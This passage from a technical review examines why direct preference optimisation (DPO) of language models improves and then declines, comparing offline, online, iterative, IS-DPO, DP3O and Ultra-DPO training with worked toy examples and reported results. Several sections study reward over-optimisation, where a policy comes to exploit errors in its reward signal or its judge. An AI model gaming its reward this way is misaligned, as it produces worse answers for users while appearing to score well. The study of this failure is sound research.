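The number of training steps doesn't explain the gap, because DPO took as many steps as online DPO started from the fine-tuned model. A second epoch of DPO also improved the 1.4B model here, so longer training is not always harmful. Swamy and colleagues had tuned the settings carefully to give DPO a fair chance.

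Their explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so a network can learn a simple reward function from fewer comparisons than it needs for a complicated policy. Reinforcement learning then has to consider only the policies that are best for some simple reward function, whereas DPO searches among all policies. The implicit reward lacks this advantage because it has to score each token as the model writes it. Each score must take account of how well the response could continue, so learning to score tokens is about as hard as learning to write.

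This theory predicts that online DPO's advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tried two such tasks:

- They asked for summaries of only two words, which leave almost nothing to plan. Online DPO improved the win rate by about one point at most.
- They rewarded summaries for sharing words, in the right order, with a human-written reference summary. A judge would need to know the reference summary, and anyone who knew it could simply copy it. Online DPO brought no improvement.

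Two further results fit the theory. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as reward models the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging summaries is fairly simple. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online DPO also barely helped, so its advantage doesn't seem to come from the extra samples themselves.

The results on the two special tasks are less conclusive than they look. Two-word summaries leave little room for any method to improve. In the word-matching task, the reward model had no access to the reference summaries for new posts, so it may just have been inaccurate. Training on an inaccurate reward would fail whether or not judging is easier than writing.

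Razin and colleagues challenge the part of the theory that says an implicit reward ranks responses badly because it also has to learn to write them. They prove that an implicit reward can score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin m while the probability of writing a correct answer grows by a factor of at most exp(m/β). For a margin of 1 and β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. If the reference policy has a 10⁻³⁰ chance of writing a correct answer, the trained policy can rank perfectly and still have only about a 2 × 10⁻²⁶ chance of writing one.

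They confirmed this with a problem whose solutions are easy to check but hard to find. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network of points that visits every point once and returns to the start. They trained Pythia-1B to prefer valid cycles to invalid ones. On new networks, its implicit reward was higher for the valid cycle 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for an explicit reward model. Yet the model never generated a correct cycle, even for the networks it had trained on.

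This is strong evidence that learning to rank doesn't require learning to write, so the lower accuracy of implicit rewards must have another cause, such as their dependence on wording. But, as Razin and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't refute Swamy and colleagues' account of why two-stage training produces better policies. If anything, the experiment is an extreme case of a DPO policy whose ranking accuracy doesn't indicate how well it writes. A separate reward model probably wouldn't have helped either, because reinforcement learning can't reward a correct cycle that the policy never samples.

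### Preferences that fit no score

DPO and the usual explicit reward models both rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response a single score. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when no set of scores matches people's preferences, however large the network.

Suppose 73% of people prefer response 1 to response 2, and 73% prefer response 2 to response 3. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each 73% corresponds to a reward difference of 1. The reward difference between responses 1 and 3 must then be 2, which predicts that 88% of people prefer response 1 to response 3. If the true figure is 73%, no set of rewards can fit all three preferences exactly, even though the majority preferences give a consistent order of 1, 2, 3. The rewards with the lowest loss predict about 66%, 66% and 80%.

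Wills and colleagues measure the misfit by going round the triangle. Let f(A, B) be the log-odds that a judge prefers A to B, which is the logit of that probability. If f comes from scores, then

f(1, 2) + f(2, 3) + f(3, 1) = 0

because each score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. In the example, the sum is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Their triangle-curl is the average of the square of this sum over randomly drawn sets of three responses. They prove that it is zero exactly when the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.

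Pooling people with different tastes can produce a larger misfit. If a third of people rank three responses as A, B, C, a third as B, C, A and a third as C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The majority preferences form a cycle even though each person's ranking is consistent. The log-odds are 0.69 for each pair, so they sum to 2.08 around the cycle. If each pair is compared equally often, DPO's best fit treats all three responses as equally good.

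Wills and colleagues prove that the best achievable loss exceeds the ideal loss by at most the sum of two terms. The first reflects the limits of the network and can be made as small as desired by enlarging it. The second is the triangle-curl divided by 24, which doesn't depend on the network's size. They also prove that the excess is at least δ²/6 times the triangle-curl if all the probabilities involved stay between δ and 1 − δ. With δ = 0.1, this lower bound is 25 times smaller than the triangle-curl term in the upper bound, so the bounds show that some excess loss is unavoidable but constrain its size only loosely.

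To connect the loss to the policy, they define contextual preference accuracy. It is the share of judgements in which the policy has raised the probability of the preferred response relative to the other one, compared with the reference policy. This is implicit reward accuracy for the whole population of comparisons, with half credit for ties. They show that it falls short of its highest possible value by no more than

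√( 2 × excess loss )

In the example with three preferences of 73%, the excess loss is about 0.011, which allows an accuracy shortfall of up to 15 percentage points. The actual shortfall is zero because the fitted scores put the responses in the right order. In the circular example, the excess loss is 0.057 and the limit is 34 points. DPO's accuracy there is 50%, compared with 67% for a predictor that could treat each pair separately, so the shortfall is 17 points.

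Wills and colleagues don't treat contextual preference accuracy as a full measure of quality, because it can improve while both responses become less likely. They report no experiments and leave a method for estimating triangle-curl from real data to future work, so readers can't tell from their results how far ordinary preference datasets depart from the Bradley–Terry model.

This kind of misfit can't explain why DPO would decline when RLHF doesn't. An explicit reward model based on scores has the same limitation, yet the policy that He and colleagues trained with one did not decline.

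### Would a policy improve before it got worse?

A limited reward model explains why the policy with the lowest loss might be a poor one, but doesn't by itself explain why win rates rise first. That rise also requires training to pass through policies that are better than the final one.

The average reward in Gopalan and colleagues' example doesn't follow the measured curves. When β is 10 and the data compare responses 1 and 3, it falls from the first step. When β is 0.1, θ ends at 10 instead of 0.1, and the average reward first drops to about 1.85, then climbs almost back to 2 as response 1 takes nearly all the probability, which is the reverse of the measured pattern.

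The other analyses don't supply the missing step either. In Razin and colleagues' theorem for one-token responses, the implicit reward ranks unseen tokens no better than chance throughout training, so this ranking never gets worse. Wills and colleagues compare the lowest achievable losses and don't follow a policy through training.

*Critical-State RL* (2026), which is about training models to use tools over several turns, contains a toy model in which longer training eventually lowers the true reward. Training optimises 1 − e^−θ, and the true reward is that quantity minus 0.15 · θ. As training raises θ, the true reward rises to 0.565 at step 10 and falls to 0.449 by step 60, while the optimised quantity keeps rising. The toy model illustrates the pattern but doesn't explain it, because the growing penalty is an assumption and the model doesn't represent DPO.

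A small change to Gopalan and colleagues' example shows that misspecification can produce the pattern in DPO. Suppose the three responses have true rewards of 1, 3 and 0, and probabilities proportional to e^(2θ), e^θ and 1. The reference policy again has θ = 0, β is 0.1, and the data compare only the first and third responses. Training raises θ steadily from 0 to 5.

| θ | Probabilities of 1, 2, 3 | Average reward | DPO loss |
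|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 1.33 | 0.693 |
| 0.6 | 0.541, 0.297, 0.163 | 1.43 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 | 1.22 | 0.621 |
| 5 | 0.993, 0.007, under 0.001 | 1.01 | 0.582 |

At first, most of the probability that response 1 gains comes from response 3, which is worthless, so the average reward rises. After that, more of it comes from response 2, the best of the three. The loss falls throughout, but the final policy is worse than the reference. RLHF with the correct reward function would have stopped at a θ of just over 0.5.

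None of these papers shows that the same thing happens in a language model. If limited capacity caused the decline, larger models should decline less. The 6.9B Pythia model did decline less than the 1B one, but larger models also differ in other ways, such as how far they move from the reference policy at a given β. Gopalan and colleagues varied the number of trainable parameters directly, but they measured the policies only after training had finished.

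The closest evidence comes from He and colleagues, who found that the implicit reward became worse at ranking the policy's own responses during training. The implicit reward may have lost accuracy where the policy relied on it, or the policy's responses may have become more alike and therefore harder to rank. Scoring the same pairs with a fixed explicit reward model would help distinguish these explanations, because that model's agreement with GPT-5.2 should also fall if the pairs were getting harder.

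## Whether a better loss is enough or fresh samples are needed

Each explanation of DPO's decline suggests a remedy, so testing the remedy also tests the explanation. Methods such as IPO, χPO and AuxDPO keep the original pairs and correct the loss. Other researchers argue that no loss on old pairs can show whether the policy's current responses are good, so something has to judge those responses during training.

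### Reweighting the old pairs

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, tried to get the effect of fresh samples from the old ones. Their argument starts with the shape of the DPO loss early in training. Writing h for the chosen response's log-ratio minus the rejected one's, the loss on a pair is roughly

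0.693 − (β/2) · h + (β²/8) · h²

The second term pushes the two responses apart and the third pulls them back together. If the current policy generated both responses, the pull has the same average direction as the gradient of a KL penalty. If the reference policy generated them, this holds only while the two policies are close. In a toy problem with four responses, the two directions diverged quickly as β fell and the policy moved further from the reference, and they could become opposed.

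Importance sampling corrects for this mismatch by counting each response according to how often the current policy would produce it. If the reference policy gives a response half the time and the current policy gives it 80% of the time, each occurrence in the data counts 1.6 times. IS-DPO, the method that Nguyen and colleagues propose, multiplies the DPO loss on each pair by

w = ( π(chosen | x) / π_ref(chosen | x) ) · ( π(rejected | x) / π_ref(rejected | x) )

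On average, the weighted loss on the reference policy's pairs then equals the ordinary loss on the current policy's pairs. IS-DPO also caps w so a few pairs with huge weights can't dominate an update.

The main experiment used Llama-3.2-3B and Reddit summaries. A gold reward model labelled the training pairs and later compared each policy's summaries with the chosen ones. Nguyen and colleagues trained for two epochs with three random seeds and compared IS-DPO with DPO, χPO, DPO with a length correction, and DPO with a supervised term. At β = 0.01, DPO and its length-corrected and supervised variants over-optimised. Their win rates peaked after 30% to 40% of the data, then fell as the KL divergence kept rising. IS-DPO's win rate levelled off or kept improving, and its KL divergence settled at about 30.

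At β = 0.1, IS-DPO moved further from the reference policy than the other methods and still had the highest win rate, so its advantage can't come only from staying close. The results on other data were more modest. After one epoch on Anthropic's dialogue data, GPT-4 preferred IS-DPO's response to the dataset's chosen response 74% of the time, compared with 71% for DPO and 67% for χPO. With UltraFeedback as the training data, χPO did slightly better than IS-DPO on one of two chat benchmarks.

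### Why the weights become unreliable

Over responses sampled from the reference policy, the weight of a single response averages 1. The squared weight averages C, the coverage coefficient, which grows as the policy moves away from the reference. An estimate from n weighted responses is then about as precise as one from n/C unweighted responses. IS-DPO multiplies two weights for each pair, so n weighted pairs are about as precise as n/C² unweighted pairs. When C is 100, a dataset of 92,000 pairs gives about the same precision as nine unweighted pairs.

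C is also at least exp(KL), so at a KL divergence of 30 it is at least 10¹³. Without a cap on the weights, the weighted loss would be useless as an estimate. The cap makes training stable, but the loss then no longer estimates what fresh samples would give. The best cap in Nguyen and colleagues' tests was about 2.7, far below the weights that the policy's typical responses would need.

So IS-DPO probably works for a different reason. The researchers found that the average weight fell during training, which shrank the updates much as early stopping would. IS-DPO effectively stops training on a pair when its two responses, taken together, have become much less likely under the policy than under the reference model. Suppose the chosen response's log-ratio has fallen to −5 and the rejected one's to −15. The weight is then e⁻²⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻⁹, so the pair has almost no effect on training.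 With β at 0.1, ordinary DPO would still push the two apart with more than half its initial strength. If the chosen response's log-ratio had instead risen to +5 and the rejected one's had fallen to −5, the weight would be 1 and IS-DPO would keep training on the pair.

Reweighting also can't provide labels for responses that nobody compared. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, any method that samples only from the starting policy needs a number of comparisons at least proportional to a coverage coefficient, whatever loss it uses. A method that samples from the current policy can improve its coverage as it trains, and the paper shows that it can then need exponentially fewer comparisons. Ordinary chat data may be much easier than this worst case.

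### Online DPO

Online DPO keeps the DPO loss but replaces the fixed dataset:

1. Developers train an explicit reward model on the existing comparisons, or choose another judge.
2. The current policy writes two or more responses to a prompt.
3. The judge picks the chosen and the rejected response.
4. The policy takes a DPO step on the new pair.
5. The updated policy writes responses to the next prompt.

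Iterative DPO does the same in larger rounds. The policy answers thousands of prompts, trains on the resulting pairs, and starts again. In many versions, the policy from each round also becomes the reference policy for the next.

The earlier example with responses A, B and C shows why this might help. Under the policy (0.4, 0.04, 0.56), a pair of fresh samples consists of C and either A or B 49% of the time. If C is a poor answer, the judge can mark it down as soon as it becomes common, whereas C never appears in the original dataset.

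*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), from Google DeepMind, was an early argument for online training. In its experiments, online methods clearly outperformed offline ones, and neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data explained the gap by itself. Policies trained offline were better at classifying pairs of responses than those trained online, but worse at writing responses. Both kinds of training over-optimised, as Nguyen and colleagues note in their account of the study, but offline policies declined more.

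Later results outside language are similar. *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) applied DPO to predicting the structure of one protein, with five random seeds. It reported the TM-score, which measures how well two structures match and is 1 for a perfect match. Offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 regardless of the number of scored samples. Online DPO did about as well with 100 samples but reached 0.71 with 1,000. In image generation, *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) compared both versions with the original model on five measures. Online DPO had the higher win rate on all five, by 3 to 19 percentage points.

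### How much comes from the judge?

Online DPO adds an explicit reward model and fresh samples to offline DPO. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) tried to separate the effects of these two additions in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*.

In one study, a gold reward model labelled Anthropic's dialogue data, and Pythia models were then trained with offline and iterative DPO. The explicit reward model used in iterative DPO started from the same fine-tuned model as the policy and was trained on the same preference pairs. It estimated preference probabilities more accurately than the implicit reward did and was better at identifying the best and worst of several new responses.

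Their own method, DP3O, uses this reward model without sampling any responses. For each pair in the original dataset, the reward model estimates the probability p that a judge prefers the chosen response. DP3O then trains the policy towards a preference of

α + (1 − α) · p

With α at 1 this is ordinary DPO, and with α at 0 the policy copies the reward model's estimate. This method gives a clear preference a larger target than a doubtful one, whereas label smoothing assumes the same error rate for every pair.

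The table shows results for Pythia-2.8B, with some labels flipped in two rows. Each figure is the average of two win rates, one against the starting model's responses and one against the dataset's chosen responses, with the gold model as judge.

| Labels flipped | DPO | DP3O | Iterative DPO, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 68.0% | 41.2% | 61.8% | 72.7% |
| 30% | 49.1% | 59.6% | 40.9% | 44.2% | 54.4% |
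| 45% | 37.6% | 39.9% | 19.3% | 12.8% | 11.3% |

With clean labels, DP3O closes half of the gap between DPO and iterative DPO. Zhang and colleagues somewhat generously call DP3O and iterative DPO comparable, though iterative DPO's win rate against the chosen responses is still about eight points higher. Training took 0.92 hours with DPO, 1.55 with DP3O and 2.67 with iterative DPO. A better loss can therefore recover much of the benefit of online training, but this one needed an explicit reward model. Results were worse with targets set by an implicit reward.

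With 45% of labels flipped, iterative DPO produced a worse model every round, and the final model won only 17% of comparisons with the starting model. The labels were hardly better than random, and a reward model trained on them ranked the fresh samples badly. Offline DPO did much less damage with the same labels.

### When fresh samples make things worse

Other studies have found the same weakness. In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B on Anthropic's helpfulness data for three rounds of iterative DPO. After each round, they sampled new responses from the policy, paired them using a 13-billion-parameter reward model, and then flipped 10% of the labels. The length-corrected win rate against GPT-4.1-nano's responses reached 28.7% in the second round and fell to 23.4% in the third.

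Fresh samples therefore don't prevent over-optimisation, but incorrect labels contributed a lot to it. In a separate comparison with the fine-tuned model, the win rate rose from 58.2% to 62.0% and then 63.9% when no labels were flipped. With 10% flipped, it rose from 56.8% to 61.5%, then fell to 59.7%.

The moving reference policy is another likely contributor. Suppose every round fits the same reward r perfectly, with the same β. The best policy after the first round is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β). The second round multiplies this by exp(r/β) again, so after three rounds the policy is proportional to

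π_ref · exp(3r/β)

This is the best policy for a β one third as large. Three rounds at β = 0.1 therefore allow as much drift as one round at β = 0.033, and any error that persists from round to round gets three times the weight. Fu and Xue avoided the fall by averaging the parameters of all the policies so far, with learned weights, and using the result as the next reference policy. With this method, the length-corrected win rate in the third round was 38.8%.

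In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) report a case in which offline training beat online training. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter judge on human comparisons, then used it to label pairs for a 3-billion-parameter policy. They measured how often a separate reward model scored the trained policy's response above the fine-tuned model's.

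| Labels and samples | Anthropic's dialogue data | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Small judge, existing pairs | 61.3% | 56.6% |
| Small judge, fresh samples | 55.1% | 46.2% |
| Dedicated reward model, fresh samples | 85.3% | 66.9% |

The first two rows weight each pair by the judge's confidence. With fresh summaries, the small judge left the policy worse than before training. The dedicated reward model also had about 0.5 billion parameters, so the judge's size wasn't the problem. Afzali and colleagues blame the shift in responses, because the small judge had learned only from the offline pairs and the policy's own responses looked quite different. The dedicated model presumably had broader training, so the last row isn't an equal comparison with the first. But the second row shows that a judge that is useful on old pairs can still do harm on new ones.

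### Offline DPO and GRPO at different values of β

In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization*, Stylianou, Martinez Nuevo and colleagues (2026) compared offline DPO and online reinforcement learning without a learned reward model. They trained small Qwen2.5 models to turn requests such as "make it warmer" into two coordinates that set a loudspeaker's sound. The reward came from about 90,000 listener choices, and malformed answers received the lowest possible reward. The table shows how often each trained model formatted its answer correctly when given a new kind of request.

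| β | DPO, 0.5B | DPO, 1.5B | GRPO, 0.5B | GRPO, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 47% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 81% | 69% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.0 | 98% | 10% | 94% | 100% |

Stylianou and colleagues attribute DPO's failures to probability moving to malformed answers that appear in none of the preference pairs. GRPO would sample such answers and penalise them.

The first row, where β is 0, doesn't support that account. The DPO loss there is 0.693 for every policy and its gradient is zero, so training shouldn't change the policy. The models had only a minimal prompt and may never have learned the format. Some of the failures at β = 0.1 could have the same cause. The results at higher β are harder to dismiss, though the 1.5B model's fall from 69% to 10% doesn't fit a simple explanation based on drift either.

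The best policy in the study was trained with GRPO and then DPO. The DPO pairs included samples from the GRPO policy, and the best coordinates wherever GRPO had missed them. Adding DPO raised the 1.5B model's reward from 0.52 to 0.60, on a scale where 1 is the best possible setting. But it lowered the reward in three of the five configurations tried for that model.

### Ultra-DPO

He and colleagues designed Ultra-DPO to combine human comparisons with fresh samples while avoiding a separate reward model. It uses the policy's own implicit reward to score the samples. Training maximises

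−(DPO loss) + λ · E[ β₁ · log-ratio − β₂ · log-ratio ]

The average is over responses sampled from the current policy. The first log-ratio, with β₁, serves as the reward, and training treats it as a fixed number. The second acts as a KL penalty. In practice, the policy generates several responses to each prompt, and each response's reward is its implicit reward minus the group's average. Therefore, responses that training has already favoured become even more likely.

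The gradient of the added term is λ · (β₁ − β₂) times the gradient of the KL divergence from the reference policy. The researchers found that β₁ should be larger than β₂, which makes λ · (β₁ − β₂) positive. The added term then pushes the policy away from the reference, whereas the KL penalty in RLHF pulls the policy toward it.

The table gives win rates against the fine-tuned model, as judged by GPT-5.2. The first column shows results for models trained on Anthropic's dialogue data, averaged over three seeds. The second shows results for models trained on UltraFeedback and tested on the AlpacaEval 2.0 prompts.

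| Method | Anthropic's dialogue data | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.3% | 69.1% |
| Online DPO | 81.7% | 68.9% |
| IPO | 84.5% | 72.8% |
| Online IPO | 83.4% | 74.8% |
| PPO | 80.9% | 72.5% |
| GRPO | 81.6% | 74.2% |
| Ultra-DPO | 87.8% | 78.4% |

Ultra-DPO had the highest win rate in both columns. Trained on half of the human labels in Anthropic's data, it also beat every other method trained on all of them.

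With GPT-5.2 as the judge, online DPO did no better than offline DPO here. A separate reward model scored online DPO's dialogue responses higher on average, but its scores varied a lot between seeds. When both methods have well-chosen settings, the advantage of fresh samples seems so small that whether it appears depends on the judge.

Ultra-DPO can over-optimise too. With β₁ fixed at 0.05, lowering β₂ at first raised the win rate, but as β₂ approached zero, the KL divergence rose sharply and the win rate fell. The method gets no new information about what people want, so it depends on the implicit reward being right about the policy's own responses more often than not. Training on the human preference pairs has to keep the reward that accurate.

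### What open-model developers do

Developers who publish their recipes mostly manage the problem by training briefly. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes one epoch of DPO, with the learning rate and number of pairs chosen by experiment. It treats dataset size as an important setting because early stopping mattered for good results. This suggests that the models peaked, since stopping early would not have helped if more pairs kept improving them.

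The pairs for Olmo 3's reasoning models are off-policy. Qwen models wrote both responses, and the developers aimed for a clear difference in quality between them. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which studies pairs of this kind, tried learning rates from 5 × 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ and a β of 5 or 10. In ordinary DPO, a β of 5 would barely let the policy move, because a gap of only 0.44 between the two log-ratios already gives a predicted preference of 90%. A β this large makes sense if the loss divides each log-ratio by the response's length. For a 500-token response, a β of 5 then works like an ordinary β of 0.01.

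Good settings for one model may not suit another. *Tulu 3* (2024), a recipe for Llama 3.1 models, used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷ and batches of 128 pairs for its final DPO models. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), OLMo 2 needed much higher learning rates than those in *Tulu 3*.

Olmo 3 also trains on fresh samples, but in a separate reinforcement learning stage after DPO. Programs check the answers for mathematics, code and precise instructions, and a language model judges general chat. The developers removed the KL penalty from this stage and saw no over-optimisation from doing so. A program that runs tests is much harder to exploit than a learned reward model, so this result doesn't show that online training on human preferences would be equally safe.

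Fresh samples also require far more computing power. *Olmo 3* reports that generating responses took about five times as much computing power as training on them for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, and about 14 times as much for the 7-billion-parameter model. These responses averaged over 10,000 tokens, and shorter chat answers would need less.

### What the remedies imply for the four explanations

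DPO's endless push to widen the reward gap between preferred and rejected responses seems to be the least important factor. IS-DPO has no finite target gap either, yet it avoided the decline. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, label smoothing gave every pair the same finite limit and scored 54.7%, well below DPO's 63.3%, even with no flipped labels. DP3O's varied targets helped, which suggests that knowing how strong each preference is matters more than having a limit.

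Missing data explains why online training usually helps, and why more offline labels didn't improve the protein model. But a fresh sample helps only if the judge ranks it correctly, and a bad judge does more harm online than offline because online training steers the policy toward the judge's mistakes. Ultra-DPO also shows that moving away from the reference policy isn't harmful in itself, since the method encourages this and still performs better.

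IS-DPO's results fit the third explanation well. The method stops training on pairs when both responses have lost most of their probability, and its win rate held up where DPO's fell. Online DPO should also reduce the squeezing effect, since its rejected responses are sampled from the policy itself. Neither method provides decisive evidence. IS-DPO also shrinks updates in general, and nobody has tested whether skipping the same number of updates at random would work as well.

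The evidence conflicts on the fourth explanation, that the log-ratio is a limited reward model. DP3O got better targets from explicit reward models than from implicit ones, which supports the explanation, but Ultra-DPO did best with the implicit reward alone. The log-ratio may be good enough to guide a policy while human comparisons keep correcting it, but too unreliable to replace a reward model elsewhere.

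### Choosing a checkpoint

A developer still has to decide when to stop training, whatever the loss. The training statistics are a poor guide, so the developer has to judge answers from the checkpoints, ideally on the same held-out prompts and against the starting model's answers. The first checkpoints should come early, because win rates have peaked within the first quarter of an epoch.

The judge should not have helped label the training data, since the policy may have learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Checking answer length is also worthwhile. In Fu and Xue's experiment, the third-round fall was 5.3 points with a length correction and 1.8 points without one, though the two comparisons used different baselines.

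Noise makes the highest-scoring checkpoint look better than it is. If ten checkpoints were equally good, their errors were independent and each was scored on 256 prompts, the highest score would on average be about 5 points too high. With 1,000 prompts, the overestimate would be about half as large. It is sensible to choose the earliest checkpoint whose score is within the noise of the highest, then score it again on new prompts. *Olmo 3* chose candidates with a suite of benchmarks and also inspected each checkpoint's answers by hand, which can catch faults that no benchmark covers.

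A checkpoint from the middle of a long run differs slightly from the end of a short one, because the learning rate usually falls towards zero over a run. Once the checkpoints show roughly how many training pairs produce the best model, training again on only that many, with the learning rate schedule shortened to match, may give a slightly better model.
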